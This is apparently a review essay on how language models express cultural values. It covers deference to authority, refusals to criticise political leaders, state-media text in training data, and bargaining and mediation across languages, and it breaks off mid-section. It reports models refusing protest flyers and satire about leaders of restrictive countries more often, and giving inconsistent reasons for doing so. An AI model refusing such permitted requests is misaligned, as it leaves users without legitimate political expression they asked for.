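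The average of 34 cannot be compared with Hofstede's score of 33 for Finland, because Luther and Brown chose the constant C so that the midpoint of their results would be 50. Their highest score is 101.6 and their lowest is −1.6, which DeepSeek V3 produced when answering as a French person. Without that one result, the same method would give a constant of 10.8, and every score would fall by 5.8 points. Scores within the table can still be compared with each other because the constant cancels out.

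The same problem affects the paper's main finding, that five of the eight models were closest to the United States when no country was named. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Luther and Brown calculated these distances from published country scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and set the constants for the other dimensions in the same way.

Luther and Brown also say that the models consistently gave democratic countries lower power distance scores than non-democratic ones. This is true of most models in the table, but DeepSeek V3 scored higher when answering as an American than as a Chinese person, and GPT-4's two scores were nearly the same. Some scores may not reflect an attitude. DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large both scored exactly 16.6 when no country was specified, which is the value of the constant. A model gets this score when its answers cancel out, for instance if it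 gives the same number for both questions in each pair.

### How models phrase a message to a superior

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) examines how models write to a boss, which a questionnaire cannot show. For the study, American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor, in which they asked for a deadline extension, declined an evening work event, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending wrong data and thanked the supervisor for an approval.

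GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, natural tone. The third added a description of Japanese business etiquette, including job titles, honorifics and apologies. A native Japanese speaker then coded how each version addressed the supervisor, how direct it was and how it softened the message.

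With the first prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the American habit of using first names and only added a respectful suffix such as *-san*. With the second, it switched to family names, and with the third, it used the supervisor's job title. With the two longer prompts, it also dropped phrases thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing, which can seem presumptuous.

None of the prompts changed the model's directness much. The model mostly showed deference by adding courtesies, such as an apology before a difficult point, and left the request or objection about as explicit as before. This could be a good compromise for an employee with a safety concern, because the supervisor would still get a clear warning.

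Some of the added humility changed the meaning. In the email about the deadline, the employee explained that a dashboard run by a colleague was out of date. With the third prompt, the Japanese version also mentioned "my failure to check properly", so the employee accepted blame that was not in the original. This could count against the employee if the supervisor later wanted to know who had caused the delay.

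The evidence is limited to one model and five emails, and one person coded all the translations. Tenzer and colleagues also had 50 Japanese speakers rate the tone, and conclude that prompts tailored to the culture can improve the fit. Their study concerns how to phrase a message the employee has already decided to send, so it cannot show whether a model would advise sending it.

### Advice about challenging a manager

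One of the ten dilemmas in the audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* comes closer to this question. A manager has made a decision that will harm a project and waste resources. The user knows a better approach, but people at their workplace consider it disrespectful to object openly to a senior, and colleagues advise keeping quiet. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to recommend caution. On the audit's five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, their advice was 0.26 points more collectivist than the survey benchmark, which the paper interprets as more deferential. In eight of the other nine dilemmas, the advice was clearly more individualist than the benchmark.

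The audit's labels do not match the survey's questions for four of the five items behind this benchmark, the same problem described earlier for Q71 and Q45.

| Item | What the audit uses it for | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
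| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in life |

The benchmark values suggest that these are more than misprints. For "authority", China has a value of 1.00, the most deferential possible, and Mexico has 5.00, the least deferential. China's value makes sense as a measure of confidence in the government, which is very high in Chinese surveys, but it is of little use for predicting whether a Chinese employee would contradict a manager.

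The scaling is also wrong. According to the paper, 1 and 5 are the ends of each question's answer scale, but a country could average 1.00 only if every respondent chose the same extreme answer. The values therefore probably show where countries stand relative to one another, so subtracting them from a score for advice makes little sense. For both reasons, neither the gap of −0.26 for the manager nor the overall gap of +0.76 deserves much weight.

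### More independence at home than at work

The audit is still useful for comparing advice across dilemmas. Adding each published gap to the average benchmark gives the LLM judges' score for the advice itself, where 3 is balanced and 5 is strongly individualist.

| Dilemma | Average benchmark | Gap | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband wants wife to give up her career | 2.4 | +1.85 | 4.3 |
| Family presses for an arranged marriage | 2.4 | +1.78 | 4.2 |
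| Families oppose leaving an unhappy marriage | 2.4 | +1.44 | 3.9 |
| Religious event clashes with a career opportunity | 3.3 | −0.04 | 3.2 |
| Manager has made a bad decision | 3.4 | −0.26 | 3.1 |

The models' advice about the manager was more deferential than the benchmark, but it was close to balanced and did not amount to recommending obedience. Their advice on marriage and women's careers favoured the individual much more strongly, with phrases such as "your career matters".

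The models gave more support to people resisting parents or a doctor than to an employee resisting a manager. In one dilemma, a student wants to leave a degree that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. In another, a patient doubts a treatment, and the family says that questioning doctors is inappropriate. The audit used Q71 as the benchmark for both, as it did for the manager dilemma. The advice to the student and the patient was more individualist than this benchmark, and the advice to the employee was less so. Because all three dilemmas share the same benchmark, its faults cannot explain the difference.

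The paper suggests that the models learned caution at work from management guides and professional forums, but it did not test this. The dilemmas may also explain the difference. An employee can object in private, and an LLM judge may score such advice as balanced. Someone who must accept or refuse a marriage has less room for compromise. The prompt about the manager also says that objecting could seriously damage the user's career, so a model might recommend caution to protect the user rather than out of respect for hierarchy.

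The study used just one dilemma of each kind, and the two LLM judges agreed only modestly. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, also scored deference to authority and gave the advice an average of 3.15 out of 5, close to neutral. But the scoring instructions explained only the individualism scale, so the judge had no definition of a high score for authority.

Most of the answers are also not cultural defaults in the strict sense, because 540 of the 840 prompts named the user's country. The 30 answers to English prompts without a country had an average individualism score of 4.23, higher than for any other type of prompt. Even the prompts without a country described what the user's family or workplace expected. The results therefore mostly show how models weigh a norm that the user describes, and the models gave such norms more weight at work than at home.

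### Do models know how much people value authority?

A model that adapts its advice to a user's society needs a realistic idea of how much people there value authority. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have one, using a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into several basic values. Their version has six: care, equality, proportionality (fair rewards), loyalty, authority (deference to traditions and leaders) and purity.

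Researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how an average person in each of 48 countries would answer moral questions, and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate how much people in Western countries value authority, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

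This is a factual error, not evidence of the models' own values. A model that overestimates Americans' respect for authority could advise an American to be more deferential than the people around them expect, though the study did not test advice. The results for Nigeria and Indonesia combine all six values, so they do not show that the models underestimate respect for authority there.

The errors remained when the researchers used local languages and new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries. However, the main human sample came from the internet and probably over-represents educated and globally connected people, so some of the apparent errors could be differences between these respondents and their compatriots.

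The results differ when models are asked for their own moral views. *AI Psychometrics*, a 2024 study, found that earlier models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did on a similar questionnaire. This conflicts with the idea that language models have always leaned against hierarchy, but *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) explains that the standard questionnaire measures how relevant people consider a factor to moral judgement. A model can call respect for authority relevant and still advise someone to disobey.

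### Criticism of political leaders

One measure of a model's deference to governments is whether it will help people criticise those in power. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten models. It compares five places that actively punish criticism of authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

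For each place, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It asked ten models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, and repeated every request five times. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, they refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive ones.

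Each percentage covers up to 2,000 requests. A language model identified the refusals, and its classifications matched human judgement in 97 per cent of a separate sample. It also counted evasions as refusals, such as a limerick that contained no criticism. The choice of places is weaker, because each group had only five and the places differ in more than their laws.

Protest is more dangerous in the restrictive places, for example, so a model might refuse to write a flyer because it could put the user at risk. The Board stresses that it sent its requests from Australia, where criticism of these governments is legal. But in the flyer prompt it wrote only that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was there. This explanation is less convincing for limericks, and the two percentages combine both kinds of request.

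Some refusals cited the law. When the Board asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that violates lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board notes that these explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

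The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether leaders were doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against them and whether the user should support them. Refusal rates for these questions did not differ significantly between the two groups. When the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. As with the bad manager, a model can disapprove of an authority and still advise against confronting it. The models usually gave danger to the user as the reason not to protest, and they often cited human rights as a reason not to support the same governments.

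The test may not reflect what people see in a finished product, because the Board used the models through cloud services, turned off the additional content filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly. The Board could not determine whether the difference came from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. The test also does not settle whether models should respect such laws at all.

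### Answers about China in Chinese and in English

One possible cause is that governments shape the text models learn from. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the dataset.

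The researchers next tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, on one of three collections: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other collections had weaker effects.

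For example, the original model and the one trained on web text both answered that China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy. This is the kind of direct evidence about pretraining text that is missing for the models' Nordic preferences. The experiment does not show how large the effect is in commercial models, whose developers use far more text and different methods.

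Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by asking them questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, unlabelled and translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time, as expected by chance.

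An LLM judge found the same tendency in four models, and it was stronger in the larger ones. The figures were 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus and 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. Questions from real users produced similar results. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example of the difference. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

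These models are now old. The researchers tested them in 2023 and 2024, according to co-author Solomon Messing's website. Newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often. This shows that they have memorised more of this material, but not that their answers are more favourable. Waight and colleagues report replicating the difference between Chinese and English answers on the newest models available when the paper came out.

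People who write in Chinese might favour China whatever the state does. To address this, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. In countries with little press freedom, the models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so. A general tendency to write well of one's own country would not produce this pattern, though countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many other ways.

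None of these questions were about what a citizen should do, and a model can describe a government favourably without advising people to obey it. But people who ask about their government in the language of a country with a controlled press are likely to get a more flattering answer than people who ask in English. The Oversight Board asked all its questions in English, so its results do not include any additional effect of language.

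## How do models bargain and mediate disputes across languages and cultures?

A model that bargains for someone or mediates a dispute needs norms about how hard to push, how openly to object and when to give way. To judge whether its norms suit one culture better than another, researchers first need to know how people in each culture handle disputes.

### How people argue about a refund

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of text-chat disputes from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries. In each dispute, one person plays a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The other plays a seller who believes the listing was accurate and all sales are final. Each reads a different version of events and learns that the other has posted a damaging review.

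The buyer and seller can negotiate over the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies. Before the chat, each person divides 100 points among these issues to show how much each one matters to them. An agreement earns each person a bonus of up to $3, depending on how many of their points they win, while walking away earns $0.70. When no partner is available, GPT-4 takes the other role, but the findings below come from disputes between people.

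Hale and colleagues designed the task around a theory that groups cultures by where a person's worth comes from. In dignity cultures, which the theory places mostly in the West, people see their worth as their own, so they may shrug off an offence. In honour cultures, typically in the Middle East or South America, people must defend their worth against others and may respond with open anger. In face cultures, typically in East Asia, worth also depends on other people, but retaliation damages it further, so people may stop showing emotion.

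KODIS has too little data to test the claim about face cultures, because no East Asian country appears in even ten pairs. Both people were American in 826 pairs, British in 148, Canadian in 135, Mexican in 96 and South African in 84. The corpus does show how disputes between people from these countries escalate. About 18 per cent ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent in an earlier collection of chats in which people negotiated a deal.

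GPT-4o scored the emotions in each message. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. In the disputes that collapsed, sellers answered anger with anger, and the buyers became angrier. In those that ended in agreement, sellers did not respond with anger, and the buyers calmed down. In deal-making, by contrast, earlier research found that anger can win concessions because it signals that someone has reached their limit. Results from deal-making may therefore not apply to disputes over a past wrong.

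The emotional signs of a bad outcome also seem to vary between countries. Hale and colleagues used half of the disputes between Americans to build a statistical model that predicts how people will feel about the result from the emotions in their chat. It explained 24 per cent of the variation in those feelings among other Americans, 21 per cent among Canadians, 19 per cent among Britons, 14 per cent among Mexicans and 5 per cent among South Africans. Either emotions work differently in these disputes or GPT-4o misidentified some of them, and the data cannot show which. Either problem would make it harder for an AI mediator trained on American disputes to detect when a dispute elsewhere is going badly.

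### The same haggling in English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested whether a model haggles the same way in two languages. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is not among the leading models of December 2026, played buyer and seller. They bargained over 12 items from Craigslist ads, two each from housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Each side had a private target price. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two took turns for up to 16 messages, until one accepted an offer or walked away.

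Eom and Khandwekar varied the language, whether the seller needed cash quickly, and the buyer's instructions. Cooperative buyers were told to concede readily, headstrong buyers were told to hold to their target and concede slowly, and the rest were told nothing about style. With three repetitions for each item, these conditions produced 432 negotiations, two of which failed for technical reasons. The agents reached a deal in 52.5 per cent of the English negotiations and 77.3 per cent of the Korean ones.

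To compare a flat with a phone, Eom and Khandwekar converted every price to a common scale:

z = (price − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

A price scores 0 if it is what the buyer hoped to pay and 1 if it is what the seller hoped to get. For example, a seller lists a bicycle at $200 and hopes to get that amount, while the buyer hopes to pay $100. The buyer offers $100 (0), the seller comes down to $170 (0.7), the buyer goes up to $110 (0.1), and the seller then offers $140, which the buyer accepts. The final score is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4, slightly better for the buyer than an even split.

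On this bicycle, the average buyer's first offer would be only $2.40 higher in Korean than in English, a difference that could be chance. Over the negotiation, though, the seller would come down about $35 more in Korean, and the buyer would go up about $9 less. The two sides would finish about $29 closer together than in English, which helps explain why they agreed more often in Korean.

The table shows how often the agents made a deal and the average price on the 0-to-1 scale when they did.

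| Buyer's instructions | Seller needs cash | Deals, English | Deals, Korean | Price, English | Price, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | no | 100% | 97.2% | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Cooperative | yes | 97.2% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| None | no | 11.1% | 50.0% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| None | yes | 38.9% | 97.2% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Headstrong | no | 13.9% | 27.8% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Headstrong | yes | 54.2% | 91.7% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

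Prices were lower in Korean in every row. Eom and Khandwekar warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because only successful negotiations have a price and the two languages produced different sets of deals. That problem hardly affects cooperative buyers, who almost always reached a deal in both languages. For them, the Korean price was lower by 0.24 without urgency and by 0.32 with it, or about $24 and $32 on the bicycle. Someone who let this model sell their belongings would probably find a buyer more often in Korean, but at a lower price.

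The rows without buyer instructions come closest to showing a default, and their English results are odd. When the seller was in no hurry, 32 of 36 English negotiations ended without a deal. In 28 of them the buyer walked away, typically within eight turns, because it treated its target price as an absolute limit and the seller held out for more. The size of the language gap therefore depends heavily on how the model understood the word "target" in English. Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, so the Korean wording may have sounded less strict.

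The experiment also provides no evidence about markets in Korea, because the Korean advertisements were translations that kept the American locations and dollar prices. One fluent Korean speaker checked them and removed friendly closing lines that the translating model had added to four of the 12 descriptions. Buyer and seller always used the same language, so the results cannot show whether the change came from the Korean-speaking buyer, the Korean-speaking seller or both.

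A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, gave weaker results in the same direction. With Qwen on both sides, the agents reached a deal in 34.7 per cent of English negotiations and 48.6 per cent of Korean ones. With only 12 items, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 29 points. Sellers again conceded more in Korean than in English, but the gap was 0.12 on the price scale, compared with 0.35 for Gemini.

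Qwen3.7 Flash also labelled acts in the Gemini negotiations that threaten the other side's face, such as rejecting an offer. These were about equally common in both languages, but sellers softened 11.7 per cent of them in Korean and 3.6 per cent in English. Sellers left most of these acts unsoftened even in Korean, so politeness may not explain the extra deals. Eom and Khandwekar only spot-checked the labels, and they do not claim that politeness caused the agreements.

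### Three games in Indian languages

Models do not always reach agreement more often when they bargain in languages other than English. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four are much older than the leading models of December 2026. Each game paired two different models, and in the non-English games the models received an English instruction to "speak and bargain only in" the chosen language.

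In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a fixed amount, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the buy-sell game, the seller has a minimum price and the buyer a maximum. In the resource exchange game, the players start with different goods and can trade them.

| Measure | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: offers accepted | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
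| Ultimatum: average first offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Buy-sell: deals reached | 97.1% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Resource exchange: units traded | 16.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

The fall in accepted offers was statistically significant for Punjabi and Gujarati, but not for Hindi. First offers were also significantly lower in Punjabi than in the other three languages. The players traded more in all three Indian languages than in English but finished with about the same amounts. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the effect of language depends on the task.

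The buy-sell game is the closest to haggling over a Craigslist item, and nearly every negotiation succeeded in all four languages. The rules probably explain why this result differs from the Korean experiment. In the buy-sell game, the buyer's maximum is above the seller's minimum, so some prices are acceptable to both. In Eom and Khandwekar's experiment, the buyer wanted a lower price than the seller did, so at least one of them had to give up part of what it hoped for, which leaves more room for language to affect whether they agree.

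Language also had little effect on prices in the buy-sell game. Of the 20 units to be split, sellers gained 7.1 on average in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the Indian languages. The difference could be due to chance, and it favoured sellers, whereas Korean favoured buyers. The choice of model mattered much more. As a seller in English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 units, while GPT-3.5 gained less than one.

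To check the effect of their English instructions, Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with the language instruction written in the target language and its script. The pattern stayed much the same, which makes it less likely that the wording of the instruction caused their results. This doesn't rule out a wording effect in the Korean study, where the bargaining roles and targets were also translated.

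### When does a difference between languages reflect a culture?

Neither bargaining study shows that the models followed Korean or Punjabi norms, or that they followed American norms in English. Showing either would require comparing the models with people bargaining over the same items. Both groups of researchers caution against drawing conclusions about human negotiators. A model might concede more in Korean because Korean text contains different manners, because the model learned from less Korean text, or because a translated instruction sounds weaker, and each of these would produce the same gap between languages.

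Results that fit a stereotype are especially easy to misread. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. They asked eight models to choose between confronting the problem directly, disengaging, and redirecting it, for instance through a compromise or a mediator. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of Gemma 4 and two of Qwen3.6.

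The models were somewhat more confrontational in English, choosing confrontation for 34.1 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 28.8 per cent in the other languages. They chose redirection for 52.0 per cent in English and 57.6 per cent in the other languages, while disengagement hardly differed. However, the non-English averages combine Japanese and Persian with Dutch and Swedish. Won and Hu did not ask speakers of any of these languages what they would do, and they say that the differences are not evidence about real language communities.

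A model's advice can also differ between answering in a language and role-playing a native speaker of it. One question was about a boyfriend who responds to every criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it wrote in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested asking him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. Without answers from Koreans, we can't tell which reply is closer to the advice they would give.

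*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison between models and people, in this case Indonesians. It uses GPT-4o to turn Indonesian news stories into 1,834 dilemmas about the principles of Pancasila, the state ideology. Each dilemma has four possible actions, none of them right or wrong, and five Indonesians answered each dilemma. GPT-4o mini sorted the actions into five styles of handling conflict, based on how far each pursues one's own aims and how far it serves the other side's. Competing serves only one's own aims, accommodating serves only the other side's, and avoiding serves neither. Collaborating seeks a solution that fully satisfies both sides, while compromising partly satisfies both.

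The researchers then removed the options and asked models to answer freely as Indonesian citizens guided by Pancasila. Collaborating was the most common style for both people and models, but people's answers were spread more evenly over the five styles. Most models overwhelmingly gave collaborating answers, often more than 75 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max gave them most often. Models similarly preferred consensus-driven advice in Rahman and Salam's test.

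Part of the gap comes from the format. People had to pick one of four actions, so they could choose collaboration only if it was among them. A model writing freely can propose a meeting at which everyone gets what they want, without having to make it work. The instruction to follow Pancasila may have added to the gap, since national unity is one of its principles.

When the models had to choose from the same four options, their answers were much closer to people's. Given only the dilemma in Indonesian, GPT-5.4 picked the most popular answer, or one tied for it, in 73 per cent of cases. On average, its choice matched that of 52 per cent of respondents, while always picking the most popular answer would have matched 62 per cent.

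The Indonesian results are still the better evidence of a default in conflict style because they include data from people, but they do not show whose norm it is. To call it Western, researchers would have to find that people in Western countries choose collaboration about as often as the models do. The habit of offering everyone a satisfactory outcome could just as well come from training models to be helpful and agreeable.

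### When to step in, and what to say

A mediator has no stake in the outcome and has to judge both when to speak and what to say. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both skills with 1,661 generated dialogues between people from different countries.

One dialogue is about a gift for a friend who has won a scholarship. Kelly, an American student, wants to buy champagne. Omar, from Mongolia, prefers a cashmere scarf, which would show respect and make his parents proud. Kelly replies that pleasing her parents has never been a goal of hers. In the eighth turn, Omar says that he sees no meaningful differences between them and that people should "live and let live". In the version without a mediator, he then insists on the scarf. In the other version, a mediator asks each of them what their gift means to them. Omar still prefers the scarf, but explains that such a gift honours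 a person's achievement in his culture.

Lee and colleagues rate such changes on Milton Bennett's Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, numbering its six stages from 0 to 5.

| Score | Stage | Attitude to cultural difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Sees no cultural difference that matters |
| 1 | Defence | Sees the difference as a threat, as "us" against "them" |
| 2 | Minimisation | Assumes that everyone is basically the same |
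| 3 | Acceptance | Regards the other culture's way as equally valid |
| 4 | Adaptation | Can argue from within the other culture's point of view |
| 5 | Integration | Moves easily between several cultural viewpoints |

GPT-4o mini generated the dialogues by playing both speakers, whose national values came from an earlier set of scenarios based on the World Values Survey. At a random point, a hidden instruction made one speaker express denial, defence or minimisation. The model being tested first has to find this turn, where a mediator should step in, and then write the mediator's message. The simulated conversation then continues, and a language model assigns a stage to each turn.

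The main measure, the trajectory score, reflects both how far a speaker moves and how long the change lasts. Progress at turn t is:

p(t) = stage at turn t − stage before the mediator spoke

The score is the average of this progress over the rest of the conversation. If a speaker moves at once from defence (1) to acceptance (3) and stays there, the score is 2. If the speaker falls back to defence halfway through, the score is about 1. A negative score means the speaker has moved down the scale.

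The table covers 158 test dialogues. The guidance described what a mediator should do at the speaker's stage, such as pointing to shared concerns when the speaker is defensive. All six models are much older than the leading models of December 2026.

| Model | Correct turn | Trajectory score, no guidance | Trajectory score, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 1.28 | 1.48 |
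| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 1.25 | 1.45 |

The correct turn was always one of six, from the third to the eighth, so a random guess among them would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. Two models did worse, and the best was right about a third of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made five of the six models less accurate. The models' messages were closer to the target, since the mediator messages in the dataset scored 1.64 on average.

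When the models mistimed an intervention, they usually stepped in too early. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the third turn in 82 per cent of the dialogues. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models mostly pick early turns out of habit, regardless of what the speakers say. The lack of variation supports this, but an early choice is not always a bad one. Kelly and Omar disagree about the gift from the second turn, so a person might well step in long before the eighth. The "correct" turn is the one where the hidden instruction took effect. Human raters checked the dialogues, stage labels and mediator messages but did not choose when to intervene, so there is no human score for timing.

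### What fine-tuning changed

Lee and colleagues trained three of the models on the other 1,503 dialogues. After each turn, the model had to decide whether to speak and, if so, what to say. The share of interventions at the correct turn rose from 32.7 to 98.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.0 to 96.9 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and from 11.3 to 91.8 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini.

Such high accuracy may partly reflect how the dialogues were made. The hidden instruction produces recognisable phrases, and Omar's eighth turn contains several standard signs of denial. A model can learn to spot these phrases without learning to notice when a real conversation is going wrong. Lee and colleagues tested for memorisation by removing the most common scenario texts from the training data, and the two larger models were still about 97 per cent accurate on dialogues with those scenarios. But those dialogues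 came from the same kinds of hidden instruction, so the test cannot rule out that the models relied on familiar phrases.

Models fine-tuned on dialogues from some countries did worse on dialogues from others. When Lee and colleagues removed every dialogue involving China, Canada or Japan from the training data and tested the models on those dialogues, accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent for Llama, 79.4 for Gemma and 39.0 for Phi. An LLM judge rated how well the messages followed the guidance at only about 2 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for Llama and Gemma in the ordinary test.

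There is also less evidence that fine-tuning improved the mediators' results. In the dialogues where a model spoke at the correct turn both before and after training, the judge's rating rose from 2.90 to 4.69 for Llama and from 3.06 to 4.21 for Gemma. The trajectory scores in these dialogues rose by only 0.16 and 0.18, which could be due to chance. The models had learned to write messages that fit the guidance, but the simulated speakers did not clearly respond better.

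### What the sensitivity scale rewards

The six-stage scale is not neutral between cultures. A speaker who says that both families ultimately want the same things (minimisation) ranks below one who talks about how their cultures differ (acceptance), though stressing common ground is an ordinary way to make peace. Under the guidance, mediators should stress common ground with a defensive speaker but not with one who is already minimising differences.

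Silence and changing the subject also score badly, because Lee and colleagues treat avoiding the topic as a sign of denial. But someone who cares about face may drop a subject because they have noticed the difference and do not want to embarrass anyone. The scale could therefore favour people who discuss disagreements openly. Lee and colleagues recognise a related problem at the other end of the scale, where a speaker may express acceptance only to save face or keep the peace.

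The scale also measures people's attitudes rather than whether they settle their disputes. Omar reaches acceptance, but he and Kelly still haven't chosen a gift. Someone who thinks a foreign custom is wrong could agree to a fair arrangement with a neighbour who follows it and still score low.

Human raters partly supported the measure. They agreed with 73 per cent of the stage labels they checked, and they preferred the higher-scoring of two mediated versions of a dialogue in 72 per cent of 93 comparisons. In a further test with 30 dialogues, trajectory scores correlated with ratings at 0.64 when the question repeated the scale's definition of acceptance, but at 0.37 when it asked whether the mediator had helped the speakers understand each other. Part of the apparent agreement therefore depends on accepting the scale's definition of success.

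All of the dialogues are in English and between simulated people. Simulated speakers have no reputation to lose, and because models tend to write agreeable characters, they may become more tolerant after any pleasant message.

### AI mediators in disputes with people

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediators in the jersey dispute. The sellers were 164 people living in the United States, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. In 55 disputes, GPT-5 mini decided after each message whether to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the mediator's messages. In another 50, the mediator was an untrained person recruited online, and the remaining 59 had no mediator.

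The clearest effect was on the sellers' emotions. GPT-4.1 scored the anger, fear and sadness in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke. It also did not fall in disputes without a mediator at the points where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in, so the sellers were probably not just calming down by themselves. GPT-4.1's anger scores agreed moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.58), but its sadness and fear scores hardly agreed at all.

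Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. People walked away from 47.3 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2 per cent of those without a mediator and 58.0 per cent with a human one. With so few disputes, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The AI mediator may have helped people find better deals when there was a good one to find. Hale and Gratch measured how much the two sides could gain from trading one issue for another:

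potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here b and s list the points that the buyer and seller gave to each issue, the dot means multiplying the lists issue by issue and adding the results, and |b| and |s| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The potential is 0 if both sides care about the issues in the same proportions, and it grows as their priorities diverge.

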